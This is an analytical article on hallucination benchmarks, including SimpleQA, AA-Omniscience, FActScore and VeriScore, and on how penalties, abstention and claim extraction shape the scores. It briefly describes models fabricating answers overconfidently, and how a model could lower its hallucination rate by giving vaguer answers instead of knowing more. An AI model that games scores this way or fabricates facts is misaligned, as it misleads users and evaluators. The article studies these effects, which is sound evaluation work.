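For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering and should answer. A model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline. At exactly 75%, the two choices are equal. (The 2025 preprint prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The *Nature* article has the correct value.)

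Giving credit for abstaining works equally well. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

With OpenAI's 2025 figures, the scores per 100 questions would be as follows.

| Penalty L | Confidence threshold t | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
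| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 |

The ranking reverses once the penalty L exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04, so almost any penalty puts the more cautious model first. Both models score lower than one that declines every question, which would score zero. But neither model was told about a penalty, so failing to account for it is hardly a fault in either.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams use and that Wei and colleagues had already suggested for SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues also propose that evaluators state the penalty in the question itself, and that they do so in the mainstream benchmarks developers already compete on instead of in separate hallucination tests.

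### Trying it on four models

In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues test whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucinations. The model answers a question twice and checks whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it declines to answer.

They ran this on all of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They report scores with no penalty for wrong answers and with a penalty of 1, and subtracting the second from the first gives the share of wrong answers. The figures below use their scores on plain questions and are approximate because those scores are rounded.

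| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Withheld answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 19% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 23% |

The method only withholds answers, so all of the improvement comes from answering fewer questions. It cuts wrong answers by a third to two thirds, but roughly a fifth to a third of the answers it withholds are correct. Accuracy therefore falls for every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the method.

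The method raises the scores of all four models when the question states a penalty of 1 for errors, and raises them slightly when it states that there is no penalty. Abstaining has no benefit without a penalty, so for that condition Kalai and colleagues changed the method and had the model pick the better of its two answers. The slight gain therefore comes from a different technique and shows little about whether developers would adopt the original method, in which the model may decline to answer.

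Stating the penalty changed the models' behaviour. With a penalty of 1 and no consistency check, GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the rule, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have scored higher by declining every question, so they were still far too confident when told the penalty.

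### What the penalty doesn't reveal

A stated penalty for wrong answers makes it rational for a model to decline questions when it is unsure, but the score doesn't show whether the model could have answered them correctly. Suppose one model can answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, and it answers those and declines the rest. Another can answer 60 correctly but is underconfident and answers only 40 of them. Both get 40 right, none wrong and 60 declined, so both score 40 points at any penalty. Only the first model's caution was well judged, because the second declined 20 questions it could have answered correctly.

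Telling the models to guess would help distinguish them, and the *Nature* results suggest that real models differ in this way. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the plain questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when there was no penalty for errors. GPT-5-mini declined nearly twice as many questions but gained only about six points. Opus was apparently declining many questions that it could have answered correctly, and GPT-5-mini comparatively few. Some of the gains will be lucky guesses, and a model that guesses right at 20% confidence doesn't know the answer in any useful sense, so one extra run isn't enough to find out what a model knew.

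Kalai and colleagues propose broadening this check by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at several stated thresholds. If the model declines more often as the threshold rises, and the answers it still gives are right more often than the threshold requires, its abstentions at least track its uncertainty.

### Objections and replies

Wei and colleagues suggested a penalty for wrong answers but noted that its size is somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues agree, but reply that this matters much less if the question states the penalty. When the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. A model that is told the penalty can adapt and do well at every value. That seems right as a defence of fair grading, but it leaves open which threshold a chatbot should use by default.

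A model's default behavior matters because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests with unstated rules are closer to real use. Such tests could in principle measure whether a model can judge how serious a mistake would be, but they would first require putting numbers on the different harms, which the researchers consider difficult. Their experiments don't rule out that a model could learn to follow stated penalties but still guess when it is unsure and the question states no penalty.

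Sorting every response into right, wrong or declined is also crude. It leaves little room for hedged answers such as "probably 1968, but check", and it treats a small error the same as a complete fabrication. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers. In the preprint, they argue that three categories are at least better than two. They also note that a long answer would count as an error if it contained a single falsehood, though it would be more natural to consider how many it contains.

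OpenAI argues that even with better search, a model will always need to be able to decline, because some questions have no findable answer. This is true of a question about an unlisted birthday, but much less so of SimpleQA, where every question has an answer on the web.

### SimpleQA Verified in 2026

Google researchers have since produced a cleaner version of the test, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), with the number of questions cut to 1,000. They removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded), corrected or dropped disputed answers, and favoured questions that three leading models had got wrong. Models with search tools get almost everything right, so the researchers intend the test only to measure what a model can recall unaided.

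Haas and colleagues also changed the grading. A response that lists several possible answers without choosing one is graded as incorrect under the original instructions but as not attempted under the new ones, so it counts as an abstention instead of a hallucination. They also accept approximate answers to many numerical questions, so some answers move from incorrect to correct. These changes alone can make a model's error rate differ between the two versions.

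They kept the F-score, but their results show that models with similar scores can differ widely in how often they answer and how often they are wrong. GPT-5 Mini scored 24.6 and o4-mini scored 23.4. GPT-5 Mini attempted 40% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 23% of all questions, while o4-mini attempted 97% and gave wrong answers to 74%.

Google's larger models, by contrast, improved by getting more answers right. According to Google DeepMind (2025), accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro, and a model can't raise its accuracy over all questions by declining more of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 99% of the questions, so it got about 44% of all questions wrong, while Gemini 3 Pro can't have got more than 28% wrong. More correct answers and fewer errors are consistent with the newer model knowing more.

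The research group Epoch AI runs the test independently and reports plain accuracy. Its *SimpleQA Verified* explains that models used to differ widely in how often they declined. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so Haiku could not have scored above 18% however much it knew. On August 27, 2026, Epoch began adding an instruction that opens with "This is a guessing game, not a test" and says that wrong answers carry no penalty. Among the models Epoch retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch retired the older scores.

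On Epoch AI's leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro now scores 74% and the best model scores 94%. Models almost never decline under the new instruction, so the best model gets about 6% of the questions wrong. The new scores compare what the models know more fairly than the old ones did. But because the models were told to guess, the scores can't show how often the same models would invent an answer when free to decline.

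## AA-Omniscience: accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, tells models taking its AA-Omniscience test that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The test's main score subtracts a point for every error. The launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), justifies this penalty by arguing that a coding attempt that might fail can still be useful, but a model should never make up a fact. Epoch AI, by contrast, tells models to guess so that it can compare what they know.

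*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health, business and software engineering. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. Each question requires a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place (24.8 million Btu per short ton). Models answer from memory, with no search or other tools.

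A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. On the coke question, "24.8" is correct and "28.0" is incorrect. "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but lacks the required detail. "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that were too easy to separate current models, dropped the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

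### Three numbers from four grades

Let A be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and I the share that it answers incorrectly. The remaining questions are those it declined or answered partially. The three published measures are:

- accuracy = A
- net score = 100 × (A − I)
- hallucination rate = I/(1 − A)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined. This differs from both rates in the SimpleQA section, where gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of all questions and 54% of attempted questions incorrectly. The AA-Omniscience definition would give 33% for the same results.

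The hallucination rate is a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, but it is easily misread as a share of all answers. The newsletter The Batch, in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, described it as wrong answers divided by total answers, and reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for one model. On that reading, right and wrong answers would add up to 142%. The model got 88% of the remaining 46% of questions wrong, or about 40% of all questions.

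Any two of the three measures determine the third. If A is accuracy, H is the hallucination rate and S is the net score, all as fractions, then S = A − H(1 − A), so A = (S + H)/(1 + H). Readers can use this to work out what share of questions a model got right and wrong, even when a leaderboard highlights only its net score and hallucination rate.

### The leaders in November 2026

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the start of November. The table combines the published figures with others calculated from them, which are approximate because the published figures are rounded. Fable's hallucination rate, for instance, could be between about 65% and 73%.

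| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% (calculated) | 5% (calculated) | 37% (calculated) | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% (calculated) | 10% (calculated) | 69% (calculated) | 46 |

Per 100 questions, Fable gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. A user is better off with Fable only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for someone who checks every answer and mainly wants leads, but it is unlikely to be true for someone who needs a drug dose.

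Carbon may still know as much as Fable, since it may have declined some questions that it would have got right.

Claude Opus 5.5 came second with a net score of 48. Its accuracy at that setting was no higher than 66%, so it got at most about 19% of the questions wrong. It therefore beat Fable's net score by making fewer errors, not by getting more questions right.

Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon's predecessor, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score wasn't in the top three, so it was at most 46, which limits Argon's accuracy to about 49%. At that accuracy, Argon would get 2% of the questions wrong and leave about half unanswered or partly answered. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon gets at least 9 more right than Argon and only about 3 more wrong. Few users would prefer Argon's answers, even though its hallucination rate is less than half of Carbon's.

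Artificial Analysis (2026) has since tested newer models, including Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the order may have changed.

### A low hallucination rate with little knowledge

MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original test in both August and September 2026. Its rate was 1%, and the next lowest in September was 12% (Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*). The ranking's headline figures don't include the model's accuracy, but it was probably very low, because Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with size among models whose size is public.

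Suppose a model answers 5% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 1%. It would get about 1% of the questions wrong and decline or only partly answer the other 94%. It would rarely fabricate, but it would be almost useless as a source of facts. Its net score would be about 4, close to the 4.8 that put Claude 4.1 Opus first in the original 2025 ranking.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model gets 50% of the questions right and 20% wrong, its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40%. Suppose it then learns the answers to another 10% of the questions, all of which it used to decline. It still gets 20% wrong, but the denominator shrinks to 40, so the rate rises to 50%.

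A Hacker News commenter pointed out in June 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher hallucination rate than GLM-5.2, 36% against 28%. But Opus answered 47% of the questions correctly and GLM only 25%. Since the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, Opus gave wrong answers to 19% of all questions (36% of 53%) and GLM to 21% (28% of 75%). Someone who chose GLM for its lower hallucination rate would get slightly more wrong answers and about half as many correct ones.

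Another commenter suggested that strong models face a harder version of the test. A model that can answer most questions correctly misses only the most difficult ones, and those may also be the ones where gaps in its knowledge are hardest to detect. If so, two models that are equally good at detecting such gaps could have different hallucination rates because one can answer more questions. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the models on questions that both get wrong.

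### What accuracy and the net score leave out

Accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had 39% accuracy, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Grok 4 therefore got about 39% of all questions wrong, and GPT-5 about 49%.

The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so models with different numbers of wrong answers can get the same score. A model with 60 right and 10 wrong out of 100 has a net score of 50, and so does a model with 50 right and none wrong. The first is more useful to someone exploring a subject, while the second is safer for someone who can't check the answers.

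With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. That is a low level of confidence for answering a question about a legal provision or a medical threshold, and the test contains many questions on law and medicine.

Jackson and colleagues worry that the penalty is too harsh. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of the 36 models they tested. They suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that always declined would then rank lower, because more models would score above 0. But a model would also gain by answering whenever its answer had more than a one-in-three chance of being right, so the score would reward giving some answers that were probably wrong. The better remedy is to publish the shares of right and wrong answers next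 to the score, since those shares don't depend on the choice of penalty.

Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its Intelligence Index, an overall score for language models. In place of the net score, the index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5% (Artificial Analysis). A model that declined every question would get 5 of the 15 available points, one more than a model that answered every question and got 40% right.

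This combination can penalize a correct answer. For example, a model resembling Fable 5.1, with 68 right, 22 wrong and 10 declined out of 100 questions, earns 6.8 points for accuracy and 1.56 for its hallucination rate of 22/32, for a total of 8.36. If it correctly answers one of the questions it used to decline, it earns 6.9 points for accuracy, but its hallucination rate rises to 22/31 and its total falls to 8.35. The loss is tiny, but another correct answer should raise the score of a knowledgeable model with a high hallucination rate.

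### New models against their predecessors

Comparing a model with its predecessor is more informative than a ranking, because both took the same test. The clearest case on the original version is Google's update from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro with an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 55% and 33. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives 40% wrong answers for the older model and 22% for the newer one. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave 18 fewer wrong answers and about one fewer right answer. Most of those 18 must have become abstentions or partial answers, because the share of right answers didn't rise.

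OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a lower hallucination rate and higher accuracy than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra at the highest effort setting, compared with 92% for Sol, and accuracy 4 points higher. The post describes this as hallucinating half as much, which is consistent with these figures. For example, if Sol got 55% of the questions right, it got 41% wrong (92% of the remaining 45%), while Astra got 59% right and 21% wrong (51% of the remaining 41%). The share of wrong answers also roughly halves for any other plausible starting accuracy.

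On those assumed figures, wrong answers fell by about 20 points and right answers rose by 4. The other 16 points became abstentions and partial answers, so most of the reduction in fabrication came from declining more often. The same was true of GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, except that its right answers fell. Either Astra declined almost nothing that Sol had got right, or its greater knowledge made up for what it declined.

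Sol's 92% is striking because every model receives instructions that it is better to admit ignorance. Sol seldom did so, which suggests that the kind of prompt users often recommend would not have fixed its overconfidence.

Anthropic moved in the other direction with Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic had introduced the model in June 2026 in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for approved organizations. Version 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic tests its models on the public questions of AA-Omniscience and reports the net score as a fraction. Its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the error bars.

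The public set had only 600 questions at the time, so a net score near 0.57 had a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, too wide to detect a modest change. But Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the full test on the Fable versions of the same two models, and those results show the size of the shift.

| Model | Right | Wrong (calculated) | Hallucination rate | Net score (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
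| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% | 43 |

Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers per 100 questions and 1.8 more wrong ones. The hallucination rate rose by 9 points, which makes the change look like a much larger deterioration. About half of the extra answers were right, compared with about three quarters of Fable 5's answers. We would expect this if Anthropic had left the model's knowledge nearly unchanged and made it guess more often. The net score doesn't reflect this change, because the points gained from the extra right answers cancel the points lost from the extra wrong ones.

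Anthropic's 0.57 corresponds to 57 on the usual scale, well above the 43 for Fable 5.1, even though Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Jackson and colleagues picked the public set to give scores close to those on the full test, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the gap. Anthropic may have used a different grader or prompt, or the published questions may have been in the training data. The two versions also have different safeguards. Scores from the two organizations therefore shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

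Anthropic had used the same scoring earlier in the year on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions written by people. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%. The other 27% were wrong, so its net score was 33. By the AA-Omniscience definition, its hallucination rate would be 68%, similar to Fable 5.1's. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right on the same questions, so the Preview model's high hallucination rate came with a large gain in knowledge.

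### Hedged and imprecise answers

The test treats some hedged answers as plain attempts, but not all. Jackson and colleagues publish the grader's instructions, which include a question about who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in epistemology. In the sample response, the model says it doesn't know the answer but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader must mark this as not attempted, although Ginet is the right answer.

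A milder hedge, such as "Probably Goldman", would presumably count as a wrong answer, just like a confident "Goldman", because the instructions reserve "not attempted" for responses that refuse, leave out the answer, ask for more context or state outright that the model doesn't know. A reader would treat the two answers very differently. Models have little room to express doubt anyway, because the prompt asks for the answer alone. The test therefore measures whether a model declines when it should, but not how well it communicates its confidence when it answers.

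A model can lower its hallucination rate without declining questions if it gives less precise answers. A partial answer does not lower the net score, and it counts in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not in the numerator. In the coke question, a model that is unsure of the decimal can say "25" to avoid the risk of an error. It loses the chance of a point but will look more reliable. Its hallucination rate would then fall because its answers had become less specific, as in the cautious version of the Marburg answer.

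The grader's instructions are also inconsistent about how closely an answer must match the reference. "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" counts as partial when the reference answer is 28 million. "1.5" counts as incorrect for a software version whose full number is 1.5.0. Such cases probably affect all models about equally, so they matter more for the absolute rates than for comparisons between models.

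### Testing without search

Many people now use chatbots that can search the web, so testing a model from memory is a poor way to estimate how often those chatbots give wrong answers. A model with a hallucination rate of 69% on AA-Omniscience might answer most of the same questions correctly if it could search. Its users would also generally ask easier questions than those in a test designed to be difficult for experts.

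Artificial Analysis replies that a model needs knowledge to search well. In the launch post, it gives the example of a question about MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which connects language models to other software. A model that doesn't recognize the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get irrelevant results. Jackson and colleagues add that a model that recognizes what it doesn't know can decide when to search, and suggest models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit systems that can search.

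The reply is a good reason to measure knowledge and self-knowledge separately from search, but it doesn't show that the hallucination rate predicts errors in a product with search. That would depend on whether the model searches when it would otherwise decline, which AA-Omniscience doesn't test.

### Safety refusals and fallback models

A model can also leave a question unanswered because its developer blocks the subject. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that screen requests to Claude Fable for dangerous content in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. When a classifier flags a request, the system either refuses it or passes it to an older model, called a fallback. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology and AI research.

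These refusals don't show whether the model knows the answer, but they can change its score considerably. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in The Batch, reports an extreme case. Vals AI, another testing company, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable from second place to 94th.

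On AA-Omniscience, a safety refusal should count as not attempted, which lowers both accuracy and the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis tests Fable with the fallback enabled, and in June it found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions (Artificial Analysis). The table shows what blocking 9% of questions would do to a hypothetical model that gets 70% right and 20% wrong when nothing is blocked. It assumes that the blocked questions are as hard as the others and that the fallback model gets 47% right and 19% wrong, like Opus 4.8.

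| Treatment of the blocked questions | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 70% | 20% | 67% | 50 |
| Refusals count as not attempted | 64% | 18% | 50% | 45.5 |
| A fallback model answers | 68% | 20% | 62% | 48 |

Refusals alone would cut the hallucination rate from 67% to 50% without making the model more honest or changing how much it knows. The fallback removes most of this distortion, but the resulting score measures a mixture of two models. That score is the relevant one for someone who uses the product through the same fallback. It is less suitable for judging whether Anthropic trained Fable to fabricate less.

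The published results for Fable 5 also changed after its release. In June, Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 40, and the Hacker News discussion quoted a hallucination rate of 48%. Together these imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 19% incorrectly. By September, Artificial Analysis listed it at 65.4% correct and about 22% incorrect, with a hallucination rate of 63.6%. Blocking fewer questions would move the figures in this direction, and the change is close to the difference between the first two rows of the table. But the June test already used the fallback, so corrected questions or a change in grading may be a better explanation. As The Batch points out, Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time, so two tests of the same model may not measure the same system.

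## Biographies and other long answers: scoring precision and amount together

Unlike a SimpleQA question, a request for a biography has no single right answer. A biography could contain ten correct claims or a hundred, so the evaluator has to decide how many are enough. That decision can determine which of two models scores higher.

### FActScore

Most scoring of long answers follows FActScore, the claim-by-claim method Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. They asked three systems for a biography of each of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators split every biography into atomic facts and checked each one against English Wikipedia. FActScore is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model judges each fact against retrieved Wikipedia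 passages.

In the table of human results below, the supported, unsupported and irrelevant shares cover all 183 prompts, and abstentions make up the rest.

| System | Answer rate | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported | Irrelevant | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
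| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 71.5% |

FActScore leaves out abstentions, so ChatGPT is scored only on the 85.8% of requested biographies it wrote. Its score is 58.3%, which is 15.8 points above InstructGPT's. If each abstention counted as a biography with no supported facts, ChatGPT's score would fall to 50.0% and its lead to 7.7 points. About half of its lead therefore comes from excluding the people it declined to write about.

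One minus FActScore is also a poor measure of fabrication, because it includes irrelevant facts as well as unsupported ones. For PerplexityAI, which searches the web, it was 28.5%. Only about 12% of the system's facts were unsupported, and the other 16% were irrelevant, often because it had copied search results that had little to do with the person.

The automatic version handles abstentions less reliably. The software that Min (2023) released doesn't detect them by default, and its general-purpose detector recognizes only those that begin with "I'm sorry" or contain the words "provide more". It would treat "I have no information about this person" as a biography. Two teams could get different scores for the same model because they chose different settings.

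The software also penalizes very short answers. If an answer has 10 or fewer facts, the software multiplies its score by exp(1 − 10/n), where n is the number of facts. The multiplier is 1 for ten facts, 0.78 for eight, 0.37 for five and 0.02 for two. Ten facts take up about two sentences, so the penalty stops a model from scoring well with one-line biographies but has no effect on anything longer, and a biography that shrinks from 60 correct facts to 11 keeps its perfect score.

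Precision alone favours brief answers because models tend to begin with their safest claims. Min and colleagues found that precision was much lower in the later parts of the biographies for all three systems. Nationality and profession usually come early and appear often in training data. A model that stops early includes these facts and omits the riskier details.

The score can also hide a large difference in the number of facts. When Min and colleagues used the automatic version to score biographies of 500 other people, two open models of the same size, Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B, scored 47.7% and 46.6%. But Alpaca averaged 16.6 facts per biography, roughly 8 supported and 9 unsupported, while Vicuna averaged 50.9, roughly 24 supported and 27 unsupported. Alpaca answered every prompt, and Vicuna declined 23% of them. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the answer rate and the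 number of facts alongside the score.

### F1@K and the choice of K

In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues added a measure of amount in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. They had GPT-4 write LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers. They also built SAFE, an automatic checker that splits an answer into claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, discards those irrelevant to the prompt, and runs several Google searches on each of the rest.

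Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared both checkers with human judgments of 786 facts from biographies. SAFE agreed with the human majority on 84% of them and FActScore on 70%, mainly because FActScore checks facts against only one Wikipedia page. But SAFE takes nearly half an hour per answer without parallel processing.

The LongFact paper's score, F1@K, sets a target of K grounded claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopt the same score. With G grounded and U ungrounded claims in an answer, it is:

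- precision = G/(G + U)
- recall = min(G/K, 1)
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), or zero if G is zero

The choice of K can decide which answer scores higher. The table compares a short answer with no mistakes to a longer one with a few.

| Answer | Precision | Recall at K = 30 | F1@30 | Recall at K = 10 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 10 grounded, 0 ungrounded | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
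| Long: 27 grounded, 3 ungrounded | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The short answer scores higher when K is 11 or less, and the long one when K is 12 or more. Whether 11 or 12 claims are enough depends on what the reader wanted, which can't be determined from either answer.

K also determines how much guessing the score rewards. As long as G is below K, the formula simplifies to 2G/(G + U + K). This has the same form as the SimpleQA F-score, so adding a claim again raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. An answer that scores 0.50 gains from any claim that is more than 25% likely to be right. Once G reaches K, recall can't rise any further, and a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be right than the answer's current precision. The best strategy for a high F1@K is therefore to guess freely until G reaches K and then become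 very cautious. This matters most when developers train a model on such a score.

Like the SimpleQA F-score, F1@K can be the same for answers with very different amounts of fabrication. At K = 30, an answer with 20 grounded claims and no ungrounded ones scores 0.80, as does an answer with 24 grounded and 6 ungrounded claims, or one with 28 and 12.

### What VeriScore changed

FActScore and SAFE turn nearly everything in an answer into claims, including text that isn't meant as fact. For example, SAFE extracts "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape" from an explanation of why beetroot is red. No search result will support that, so the comparison counts as ungrounded although the model invented nothing. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions, advice, hypotheticals and personal experiences. It also shows the extracting model the neighbouring sentences, so the model can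 replace "he" or "the film" with a name. Song and colleagues asked three annotators to compare VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's for texts from eight sources, and the annotators preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments.

This removes some ungrounded claims that were never fabrications, but most of the ungrounded claims that remain are unconfirmed rather than contradicted. Of the 320 claims that people checked against search results, Song and colleagues found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive, so only 6% of the claims without support were contradicted. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The researchers searched at length and found nothing for or against it.

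For each kind of prompt, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they tested. K is 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. This fits the target to the task better than a single number would, but it makes recall relative to the other models. If every model wrote answers half as long, K would also halve and recall would stay the same.

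With K fixed, saying less can lower a model's F1@K score. Song and colleagues tested the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average response fell from 16 sentences to 8.6, and the average score fell from 56.0 to 43.5, a drop they attribute to lower recall. They don't conclude that the November version is clearly worse, since it is debatable whether longer responses are always better. On prompts that need only a short reply, a concise model scores lower if the other models added background.

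### Errors in extracting the claims

All these scores depend on a language model splitting the text correctly. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) ran four extraction methods, including their own, Claimify, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for each method. They checked whether the answer entailed each claim and how much of the answer's verifiable information the claims captured.

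| Method | Claims checked | Claims entailed by the answer | Verifiable information captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |

An extractor sometimes attributes a claim to the model that its answer doesn't entail. With DnD this happened for about one claim in nine, and an evaluator would blame the model for any of these that were ungrounded. VeriScore rarely makes this mistake but misses almost half of the verifiable information, so it undercounts what a model says. The number of claims also differs almost fourfold between methods, so a target of 30 claims would be easy to meet with DnD and hard to meet with VeriScore.

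Claims can lose context during extraction that changes the verdict. If John Smith defended government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles, an extractor may record only "John Smith supports government regulations". A search may then find that Smith opposes them in health care. Metropolitansky and Larson restored the missing context and checked the claims again with Google Search. The verdict changed for 11% to 13% of claims, depending on the method. The changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. For SAFE, 7.0% of claims lost their support and 5.5% gained it, so the share of supported claims fell by only 1.5 points. Overall precision can therefore be roughly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

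*VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, gives further reason not to worry much about totals. Its developers inspected 120 pieces of text and found problems with how the system split 11 of them, but no invented or omitted claims. Correcting the splits changed the score by an average of 0.006 across the 120.

Other errors depend on how a model writes, so they could distort a comparison between two versions. *VERISCORE*'s longer claims often failed because no source covered every part. But *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when an extractor leaves a compound claim whole, the checker tends to accept it on evidence for only part of it. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that extractors often miss facts spread over several sentences. A new model that explains more and lists less could appear to make fewer claims, or more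 accurate ones, because the extractor handles its prose differently.

### Relevance, repetition and importance

Even perfect extraction wouldn't show whether the claims are useful. VeriScore doesn't check whether a claim is relevant to the prompt. SAFE does, but Song and colleagues found that its filter also removes legitimate claims.

Repetition can also distort the count. From one sentence about Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, SAFE extracted four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums and that it is one of the best in the world. The last claim alone tells a reader nearly as much as all four. *MedScore* (2025) notes that such overlaps in medical answers can raise or lower a score, because the same right or wrong information is counted several times. SAFE also extracted the claim "3.2 is a number." Under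 F1@K, a trivial claim like this, if grounded, counts as much toward the target as a grounded diagnosis.

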